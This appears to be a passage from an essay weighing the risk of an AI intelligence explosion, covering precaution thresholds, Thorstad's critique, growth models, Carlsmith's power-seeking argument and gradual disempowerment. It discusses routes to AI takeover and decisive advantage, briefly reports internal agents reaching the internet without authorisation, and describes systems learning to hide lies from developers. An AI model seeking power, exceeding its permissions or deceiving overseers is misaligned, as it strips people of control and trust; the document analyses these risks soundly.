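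If the chance of catastrophe given an explosion is still 10%, an explosion must be more than 10% likely for the risk it adds to exceed the 1% threshold. Someone who calls an explosion possible and means a 3% chance gets an added risk of only 0.3%. On that estimate, explosions alone don't justify the measure.

Catastrophes without an explosion also count towards p. A 1% risk in the other 80% of futures adds 0.8 percentage points, for a total of 2.8%. Incident reports could help reduce this part of the risk because they could help with dangerous AI however it arose, but a limit on how fast AI may improve would do little about systems that improve slowly anyway. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that slowing or pausing AI to stop an explosion is what people worried about safety should be discussing.

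Because of that 1%, even a measure sure to prevent an explosion would reduce the risk by only 20% × (10% − 1%), or 1.8 percentage points, not the full 2.

### Cheap steps and expensive ones

The threshold depends on the ratio of cost to effectiveness, so a weak measure can be easier to justify than a strong one. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost, as a share of L | Fraction of the risk removed | p must exceed |
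|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirements | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safety rules for automated research | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| A halt to development | 2% | 50% | 4% |

If p is 2%, the reporting requirements and the safety rules are worth adopting, but the halt is not, even though it would remove by far the most risk. Bengio wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. How strong the evidence must be depends on which measure a sceptic rejects. A sceptic must be more than 99.9% sure that there will be no catastrophe to reject the reporting requirements in the table, but 96% is enough to reject the halt.

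Another advantage of reversible steps is that a government can stop paying for them if it finds the danger was exaggerated. A halt is partly reversible, since a company can resume training afterwards. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. But if a halt delays a cure, the deaths caused by the delay can't be reversed.

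Reporting also gives governments information, whose value the simple rule leaves out. In the example, halting development today would save 2% × 50% = 1% of L and cost 2%, so it isn't worth doing. Suppose instead that the government halts development only if reports show that an explosion has begun. The probability of catastrophe is then 10%, so the halt saves 10% × 50% = 5% of L and costs 2%, a net gain of 3%. The explosion has a 20% chance, so being able to respond this way is worth 20% × 3% = 0.6% of L today. The government could reasonably spend up to that amount on reporting and on a tested way to pause research. This is a strong argument for preparing a halt well before ordering one would be justified.

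This argument assumes that a halt would still work after the explosion had begun. If a halt at that point removed only 10% of the risk, it would save 1% of L but still cost 2%, and the preparation would have achieved nothing. Chan and colleagues warn that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. If they are right, governments would have to act on early signs and would sometimes halt research when no explosion was coming.

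### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A well-known weakness of the rule is that it justifies almost any cost if L is large enough, however small p is. If the loss in the 1% example were a million times larger and the measure cost the same, the threshold would fall from 1% to one in a hundred million.

Philosophers call an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands money and threatens astronomical harm to anyone who refuses. The victim is nearly certain that the threat is empty, but the harm is so large that the expected loss from refusing still exceeds the sum demanded. Anyone could therefore rob a person who always minimized expected loss by making up a large enough threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Yudkowsky and Bostrom with this finite version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as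 if God exists because the possible reward is infinite.

The writer Cory Doctorow makes this charge against Bengio. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he describes a public debate in which Bengio repeatedly insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to act. Doctorow asks how anyone would know that such a bet had been lost, since believers can say that creating superhuman AI needs a little more money, however much companies have already spent.

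It is easier to say what evidence would count against an intelligence explosion than what would count against the existence of God. Measurements of how much research AI performs, and of how much each improvement helps with the next, could make an explosion look much less likely. Chan and colleagues recommend collecting these measurements, among other things.

In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%, and Bengio replies that such probabilities "are not Pascal's wager territory". He is right about a probability of that size, and the argument also works without an infinite loss. But the 5% comes from a poll of opinions, and Bengio agrees that polls can't settle policy alone. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the questions' wording.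 Someone who thinks the experts have no good basis for 5% can still say that the true figure is far lower.

The calculation stops being useful when p is too small for people to reason about. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason passably about chances of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Every threshold in the table is at least 1 in 1,000, so the argument for those measures doesn't depend on probabilities that small.

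Another response is to ignore any risk below some level of plausibility. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* proposes this, and suggests that it would exclude the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. But the article treats the loss from any risk above that level as infinite, which brings back the original problem. Once AI counted as a plausible risk, no precaution would be too extreme, so it is better to keep L finite.

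Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a more principled solution. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. It is hard to object to choosing a dominant option. Tarsney shows that when people are uncertain enough about how well the rest of the world will go, many bets that are better on average also become dominant, but bets that depend on sufficiently tiny chances of extreme payoffs may not. A person could therefore accept ordinary precautions against a 2% risk and still refuse to pay the mugger.

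The argument for acting on AI is most vulnerable to Pascal's mugging when it counts all the people who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley concede that counting them "overshoots", since it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Their own calculation avoids the problem by counting only American lives, and about 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive.

### The costs of precaution

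Precaution can also do harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who argues against regulating AI for existential risk because it would obstruct progress with "extraordinary benefits" when there is no consensus that the risk is real. A rule that forbade anything possibly catastrophic would ignore these benefits. It might also contradict itself, because giving up a technology that could prevent pandemics is dangerous too.

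Lost benefits should be counted in C, so the threshold calculation accounts for part of this objection. Bengio argues that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later to control the risks first. That argument is persuasive for a short delay that removes a lot of risk, but much less so for a long delay that removes little.

Some of the benefits of AI are as uncertain as the danger. If only an intelligence explosion could deliver some treatments quickly, and an explosion has a 20% chance, then the expected loss from halting AI development is a fifth of those treatments' value. A critic who discounts the danger because an explosion is uncertain must discount these benefits in the same way. The benefits of existing AI need no such discount, which is one reason to restrict automated AI research and leave ordinary uses alone.

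*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* explains that when a catastrophe is possible, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks regulators only to choose the cheapest way to achieve their aim, not to do a full cost-benefit analysis. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much safety they should aim for.

Regulators can also misuse their powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. This could increase the risk that a small group seizes power, even if it lowered the risk of losing control of AI.

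### Races

Taking an explosion seriously can also lead people to want one sooner. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) calls for action even though it is unclear to her whether an explosion is possible or likely. But the same article cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested that AI systems that help make smarter ones could give the United States a lasting advantage over China. If an explosion might give one country a decisive lead, rival governments each have a reason to reach one first.

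A race can cancel most of the value of a precaution. Suppose the measure in the 1% example removes 10% of the risk if other countries don't react, but increases the risk by 20% if a less careful rival takes the lead. If there is a 30% chance that the rival takes the lead, the average reduction is 0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 20%, or 1%. The threshold for p then rises from 1% to 10%. If that chance is 40%, the measure would do more harm than good at any p.

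Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those who most underestimate the danger. If the more careful developers hold back, they could therefore leave the decision to the least careful.

Bengio replies that uncontrolled AI would threaten every country, so rivals have a common interest in avoiding it. But they also need a way to check that the others are keeping to an agreement, and Bengio admits this is difficult for software, which is easy to modify and hide. Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification, which suggests the tools aren't ready yet.

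This objection is much stronger against a halt by one country than against reporting. A government can require its own companies to report on their research without slowing them down much, so rivals gain little. Reports could still encourage a race if they showed that one company was close to an intelligence explosion and the news leaked.

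## The view that a possibility is not yet a reason for much belief

A small chance of an intelligence explosion can justify modest precautions, but whether to do more depends on how small the chance is. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people should give the hypothesis little credence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that its defenders have mostly shown that an explosion could happen, which is a poor reason to believe that it will. He doesn't argue that one is impossible. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among the critics who find the argument's assumptions about growth undersupported. Other critics it lists point to shortages of computing power or to flaws in how people construct arguments about catastrophe.

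### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad challenges the claim that AI will improve its own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. Some defenders have in mind machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people. The claim is false if AI improves quickly but steadily, or if it accelerates for two years and then levels off.

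He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. So a reader could accept his whole case and still expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years.

Accelerating growth is a much stronger assumption than it sounds. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, as in Bostrom's model.

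Accelerating growth tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Late in 2026, it is a little over eight billion. Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He thinks sustained hyperbolic growth is such a claim, so its defenders need strong evidence. It isn't enough to show that it is physically possible, that the evidence doesn't rule it out, or that "a few suggestive considerations" favour it. Until they provide strong evidence, he recommends a low credence. His 2022 working paper recommended a "very low" one, and he gives no number in either version.

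The strength of this argument depends on the starting probability. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. It should then raise a starting probability of 1% to about 9%, and one of 20% to about 71%. The population example is a good reason to give a low starting probability to growth that continues through several orders of magnitude. It is a much weaker reason to do so for a short burst, because population did grow very fast for a while.

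Thorstad also writes that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial", which goes further than his argument does. A weak case for a claim leaves it unproven, and we can conclude that it is obviously false only if it was very improbable to begin with.

More than sixty years have passed since Good described an intelligence explosion, and nobody has seen one. This is very weak evidence against the idea, because Good's prediction was about what would happen once machines could design better machines, and until recently they did hardly any of that work. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing just 1% of research and development on its own as late as March 2026. People who expect an explosion and people who don't would both have predicted that none would happen before then.

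### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

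Improving computer chips also became harder over time. Companies kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the same pace. Thorstad expects progress in AI to become harder too. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't avoid the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

This is convincing but incomplete. Ideas can get harder to find during an explosion, provided AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty does. If each doubling of AI's capability also doubles its research workforce, progress slows only when each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the one before.

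By that standard, the chip figures are surprisingly encouraging for believers in an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in the period while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling required only about 14% more effort than the last. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but a workforce that doubled each time would have grown about two millionfold while the difficulty grew eighteenfold.

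Better chips never doubled the number of chip engineers, and ideas for better AI software may run out much faster than ideas for better chips did. The example shows that someone can accept everything Thorstad writes about diminishing returns and still expect an explosion, but it doesn't show that one will happen.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole process can go. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and he expects AI research to have several such bottlenecks. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he doesn't find it plausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

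Current evidence supports this part of his case best. Suppose AI's 26% share of the work at Anthropic in August 2026 reflects working time, and AI did its part instantly. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. But the limit rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work, to ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. A bottleneck that looks severe today could matter much less in two years, unless it is something like a long experiment that more researchers can't shorten.

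Thorstad does not consistently distinguish slowing growth from ending it. He first writes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he writes that one is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". A tenfold limit would rule out the thousandfold gains he argues against but still allow ten years of progress in one.

His argument from physical limits relies on chips as well. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if companies push too much energy through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these. That is surely true, but the obstacles could appear just above human ability or far beyond it. An explosion driven by software also doesn't need smaller transistors, at least at first.

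### Whether intelligence keeps up with computing power

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would be about 33 million times more intelligent than fifty years earlier, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements. If intelligence works the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

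But what counts as "linear" depends on the scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings showed. Some scores also have a ceiling, so a program that already predicts 90% of cases correctly can't double its score, however capable it becomes.

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He invites defenders to name a better measure that has grown exponentially, and he wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. For an intelligence explosion, chess ratings matter much less than how much AI contributes to AI research. The Anthropic figure, which rose from 1% to 26%, at least measures that contribution. It doesn't meet his challenge, because it covers one company over five months and a percentage can't grow exponentially for long. But it suggests that linear progress at chess is a poor guide to what AI can do for its own development.

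His argument works well against anyone who infers from faster computers that intelligence will grow equally fast, but less well against people who expect the gains to come from better software.

### Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers cited the difference between Turing and an average person as evidence that smarter designers produce proportionately smarter machines. Thorstad replies that one example from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the same returns will last through many generations of AI. Chalmers also treats intelligence as if it were skill at design. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

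These objections to the example succeed, but the last is out of date because AI now does some of the work of designing its successors. Researchers can measure how much a better system adds to that work instead of arguing from Turing.

Thorstad is less successful against Bostrom's assumption of steady doubling under constant effort. He objects that the effort rose eighteenfold and that intelligence didn't double along with the hardware. He concludes that improvement was getting harder and that Bostrom's model, once corrected, wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

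The rise in effort matters much less than this suggests. Bostrom's "difficulty" is the effort needed for a gain of fixed size, such as one more unit of capability, rather than for a doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort rose by a factor of 18 while chip capacity rose by a factor of about two million, so the effort per unit of gain fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

That is a slightly slower fall than Bostrom assumed, with difficulty inversely proportional to capability to the power of 0.8 instead of 1. With the same starting speed, capability in his equation then becomes infinite after about 23 months instead of 18.

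So the disagreement about Moore's law depends almost entirely on Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. This is mostly a question of how to measure intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then steady progress did take eighteen times the effort by the end, and improvement was getting harder. If intelligence rises in proportion to hardware, Bostrom was nearly right.

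### What follows for existential risk and longtermism

Thorstad attributes the best-known argument that AI could end humanity to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The argument starts with an intelligence explosion that puts one AI system so far ahead of everyone else that it can impose its goals on the world. Thorstad thinks that if such an explosion is improbable, anyone who still expects a catastrophe has more to explain.

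If AI develops slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is less clear how one system would come to dominate. An argument for catastrophe must also explain how AI without extraordinary powers could destroy humanity. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. If the danger is far in the future, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually cause it, and later generations might be richer and better informed.

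The claim that powerful AI is far off has held up worst. If Chan and colleagues are right about how soon AI will take over AI research, powerful AI could arrive soon even without an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad also worries about the effect on charity. Many longtermists, who think that making the far future go well is a key moral priority, give money to prevent AI catastrophes. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 recording for the podcast Into AI Safety, he estimates that arguments about existential risk from AI have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps billions. Some of that money could have saved lives at about $5,000 each. The host, Jacob Haimes, puts 2024 spending on AI safety at only about $180 million, compared with roughly $150 billion of private investment in AI. Thorstad replies that donors who claim to do the most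 good with each extra dollar have set themselves a high standard.

If charities can save a life for $5,000, and could spend $10 billion equally well, that money would save two million people. To save as many on average, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by about 0.04 percentage points.

Suppose an explosion would lead to such a catastrophe 10% of the time. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 20% chance sees a 2% risk, and the work needs to remove only a fiftieth of it. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 1% chance sees a 0.1% risk, and the work would have to remove 40% of it. The second person should probably give to global health, unless they see a large risk from AI without an explosion. A longtermist would also count future generations, which would make the work far easier to justify, but Thorstad rejects the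 view that the far future should come first.

### The weak hypothesis

In July 2025, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers who wrote the review with Bales, replied to Thorstad and other critics. When announcing their paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that there are more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis, and fewer good ones against it, than many philosophers assume.

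Kirk-Giannini's post *Rebooting the Singularity* takes the singularity hypothesis to be that rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. This general statement doesn't require growth to keep accelerating, or machines to become a thousand times more intelligent than people. The post distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and considers the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety, with much better arguments for it and less compelling objections.

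Thorstad regards this kind of move as a retreat. He tells Into AI Safety, without naming anyone, that people have begun to defend a "weak" hypothesis that AI will improve, though not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and will reach general intelligence without surpassing people by orders of magnitude. He calls this "an entirely different claim" and thinks its defenders use the word "weak" to back away from what they used to say.

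Thorstad is right that the weak hypothesis is a different claim, and evidence for it shouldn't count as evidence for the strong one. But the weak hypothesis isn't new. In 2010, Chalmers allowed decades for the step to superintelligence. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, yet more than half gave a weakened form of the explosion argument over a 40% chance of being right. In any case, the history doesn't affect whether the weak hypothesis is true.

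Most of Thorstad's reasons have much less force against the claim that progress will be rapid for a few years. That claim is less extraordinary than hyperbolic growth through several orders of magnitude, so it needs less evidence. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Physical limits matter little unless they lie close to human ability. And although intelligence may grow more slowly than computing power, AI only moderately better than human researchers could still do an enormous amount of research if companies ran many copies.

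Bottlenecks remain a serious problem for the weak version. If experiments or chip factories limit research to twice its present speed, there will be no rapid progress of any kind.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* makes a similar distinction. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that AI improving itself could quickly change capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Many of these milder cases would count as intelligence explosions under the rough threshold that Chan and colleagues use, which is years of advances arriving within months.

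The weak version can easily account for more of the risk than the strong one. If the strong version has a 2% chance of being true, and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it is, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the total risk. If there is a further 30% chance that only the weak version is true, with a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case, that adds 3 points. Someone could therefore agree with Thorstad about the strong version and barely change their estimate of the total.

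This depends on the weak version being nearly as dangerous as the strong one, and Thorstad's questions about existential risk bear on that assumption. A fast rise to somewhat above human ability might leave too little time to test new systems or set up safeguards, but it doesn't obviously give one system the power to overcome everybody else. The weak hypothesis is much easier to believe than the strong one, but it takes more argument to show that it would lead to a catastrophe.

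### Whether a thousand copies are a thousand researchers

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a semi-endogenous growth model and evidence from machine learning. Economists use this type of model when research drives growth but each further gain takes more research. In their model, the parameter γ (gamma) describes how the number of AI researchers rises with effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. They set γ to 1 by default, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of researchers.

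A simple model of this type shows why γ matters. Keep hardware fixed, assume that AI does all the research, and let Q be the total research effort so far. Suppose that each doubling of Q doubles the efficiency of software s times, and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce γ times. The workforce is then proportional to Q to the power of sγ. Since the workforce is what adds to Q,

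**dQ/dt = cQ^r, with r = sγ and c a constant.**

Each doubling of Q takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. If s is 1.3 and γ is 1, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last. If γ is 0.7 instead, r falls to 0.91 and each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last.

A reader of Kirk-Giannini's post objected to setting γ at 1, arguing that two AI systems are identical, unlike two new colleagues, who bring different ideas and training. The reader added that doubling a chatbot's computing power doesn't make its answers twice as good.

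Kirk-Giannini replies that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so the quality of a single answer is the wrong comparison. He imagines copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The copies would start out with the same ideas, but people learn and have new ideas as they work. A company that keeps hiring, by contrast, gradually has to settle for less able researchers than Ava. He is confident that γ is close to 1.

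The reader agrees that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expects a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory" in which everyone has the same blind spots. This seems right for very large numbers of copies. Developers could train the copies differently or give them different instructions, but nobody knows how much of a human research community's variety this would reproduce. The value of 1 is therefore a guess for ten million copies, though it is a reasonable starting point for ten.

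The evidence on s is uncertain too. The same reader found mistakes in the figures the paper cited from earlier research, and Kirk-Giannini acknowledged two errors. One corrected range for r runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with either slowing or accelerating progress.

The weak hypothesis could still be true even if the reader is right about copies. In the case where γ is 0.7 and progress slows, the tenth doubling of Q takes a little over five months if the first takes three, and all ten take about 40 months. Total research effort would grow a thousandfold in less than three and a half years, without progress ever accelerating.

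## The view that AI could cause catastrophe without an explosion

Thorstad thinks that people who no longer expect an intelligence explosion but still expect a catastrophe have to explain how less extraordinary AI could cause one. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already attempted this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divides the argument into six premises, none of which mentions AI improving AI.

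### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to work out what they could achieve by gaining power over people. This is a much lower bar than superintelligence, because a system could meet it by being extremely good at hacking and persuasion while remaining mediocre at many other things.

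He then asks how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each credence in the table is conditional on the premises above it, so he can multiply them.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
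| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and warns readers not to take it too seriously. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Others have since assigned their own probabilities to the premises, and some dispute whether multiplying them gives a fair estimate.

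In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but left the six credences in the report unchanged. Shortly before joining Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This claim is broader than the one in his report because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to AI that seeks power.

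His first credence now looks low. If Chan and colleagues are right that AI will do most AI research within a few years, systems of the kind he describes will probably be possible long before 2070. Raising the first credence to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of 7.9%. But the others might change too, because researchers would have less time to learn how to make these systems safe if they arrived earlier.

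### Required premises and aggravating factors

Carlsmith writes that he is less focused than some others on AI improving itself. His argument doesn't assume any particular kind of "take-off", his term for the move from weaker AI to much more powerful and risky AI. The take-off need not be fast, be faster than past trends would predict, or leave one group far ahead of everyone else. It also need not involve an intelligence explosion or a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He disagrees with the assumption, common in his experience, that the danger depends on some combination of these.

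He does discuss rapid progress when he asks whether people could correct systems that had started to seek power. They often might, because a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and better safety standards. But if AI improved very quickly, perhaps because companies had automated the research, people would have less time to learn from each failure. There would also be more upheaval, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage.

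In Carlsmith's argument, then, an explosion is an aggravating factor: it makes catastrophe more likely, but the argument can reach its conclusion without an explosion. Proving that no explosion will happen therefore wouldn't refute the argument, just as ruling out wind doesn't rule out a forest fire.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that if Carlsmith's first four premises are true, an explosion has a 25% chance. Suppose also that humanity permanently loses power in 70% of cases with an explosion and 30% of cases without one. The overall chance of losing power is then 25% × 70% + 75% × 30% = 40%, which is Carlsmith's credence in the fifth premise.

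If someone proved that there will be no explosion, Carlsmith's fifth credence would fall from 40% to 30%, and his total from 5.1% to 3.9%. The total for an argument that required an explosion would fall to zero. If someone proved that an explosion is certain, his fifth credence would rise to 70% and his total to 9.0%. Ruling out an explosion might also lower his first credence, because automated research is one reason to expect powerful AI soon, but it wouldn't come close to refuting his argument.

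This depends on the 30% figure. Someone who thinks that people would nearly always regain control if AI improved slowly might replace it with 1%. For that person, an explosion is nearly a required premise, even though it isn't on Carlsmith's list.

Bales and colleagues also treat the danger from power-seeking AI and the case for an explosion as separate arguments that connect in two ways. AI with unintended goals might set off an explosion by improving itself to achieve them. Or people might set off an explosion themselves and end up with extremely capable AI that seeks power because it has the wrong goals. Either power-seeking or an explosion could also happen without the other.

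They also describe several ways AI could gain power. One is to become far more capable than any human, which an explosion would make much more likely. But AI might also gain power through sheer numbers, because software is easy to copy and many copies could work together. And people might hand power over, as armed forces would if they let AI control their drones.

Carlsmith illustrates the last possibility with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimpanzees don't particularly care about helping humans. Even so, when a pandemic arrives or an election is close, somebody will want to use them, and those who refuse may lose to those who don't. The story helps explain why people might use AI they didn't fully trust, but it doesn't show that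 the AI would then try to take over.

### Gaining a decisive advantage slowly

AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, considers how AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over humanity to pursue its goals without effective interference. AI has this advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world, and it can start an intelligence explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. These are different skills, so AI might gain the advantage before it can start an explosion. For example, it might find a weakness in human defences that no person would have thought of, or become so good at engineering other than AI development that its machines outcompete people.

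An AI system might also lack the motivation to build a better one, which Chalmers counts as a defeater. AlexMennen's reason is that the system might be unable to make its successor share its goals.

When AlexMennen wrote this, AI was not yet good at programming AI, so it was reasonable to suggest that programming AI might be one of the hardest tasks for it. That looks much less plausible now that AI does a substantial part of the research at Anthropic. But AI could still gain a decisive advantage slowly, even if the suggestion is wrong. It could take over AI research, make steady progress without ever accelerating, and end up far ahead of people.

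AlexMennen acknowledges that the slow route looks less dangerous in some ways. The AI's lead would be smaller, so an attempt to take control would be more likely to fail. People would have a better chance of containing the system, or noticing a problem and stepping in. Several AI systems would also probably gain a decisive advantage over people at around the same time, but not over each other.

Asterisk's reviewer raised the possibility that several slowly improving systems would keep one another in check. Carlsmith answers that chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them, even though no single human or institution rules the world. If nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways, competition between them might not help people at all. It is far from certain that nearly all of them would. If only a few did, people could use the others to detect and stop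 them, and Carlsmith expects future defences to be much better than those of 2021.

A slow rise would also give people more warnings, and he thinks these might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But he gives several reasons not to count on them:

- Developers might fix the behaviour they see without fixing its cause. An AI system that they punish for lying may learn only to avoid lies that they can detect.
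- More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so incidents could become rarer without the systems becoming any safer.
- People don't always act on warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse.

The climate comparison is helpful but imperfect. Damage from an AI system that seized infrastructure or stole billions of dollars might be much easier to trace to its source than climate damage, which would make a strong response more likely.

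### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation through many small decisions to let AI do things that people used to do. This kind of scenario doesn't require AI to seek power, a sudden jump in AI's abilities, or a coordinated plan among AI systems.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They think the need for human work is part of the reason, along with voting and consumer choice. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. Governments similarly depend on their citizens for taxes and labour.

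If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers have less influence over what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to reverse the process.

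Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain well off, perhaps living on government payments, while losing nearly all influence over the economy. Or AI might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggled to meet their basic needs. The second outcome could plausibly end in extinction. The first is less obviously an existential catastrophe, although Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would have lost the ability to direct its own future. Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise doesn't settle the question, because he is concerned with AI that takes power from people against their will.

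Better control of individual AI systems isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Every system might do exactly what its owner asks while competition among the owners leaves most people with no influence. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking, so any risk from gradual disempowerment is additional.

The argument still needs strong premises. AI has to become better than people at nearly everything that gives them economic and political influence, even if that takes decades, and people have to fail to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise, protest and fight over AI, possibly well before it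 can replace them. How they react will depend on what they believe about AI as well as what it can do, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

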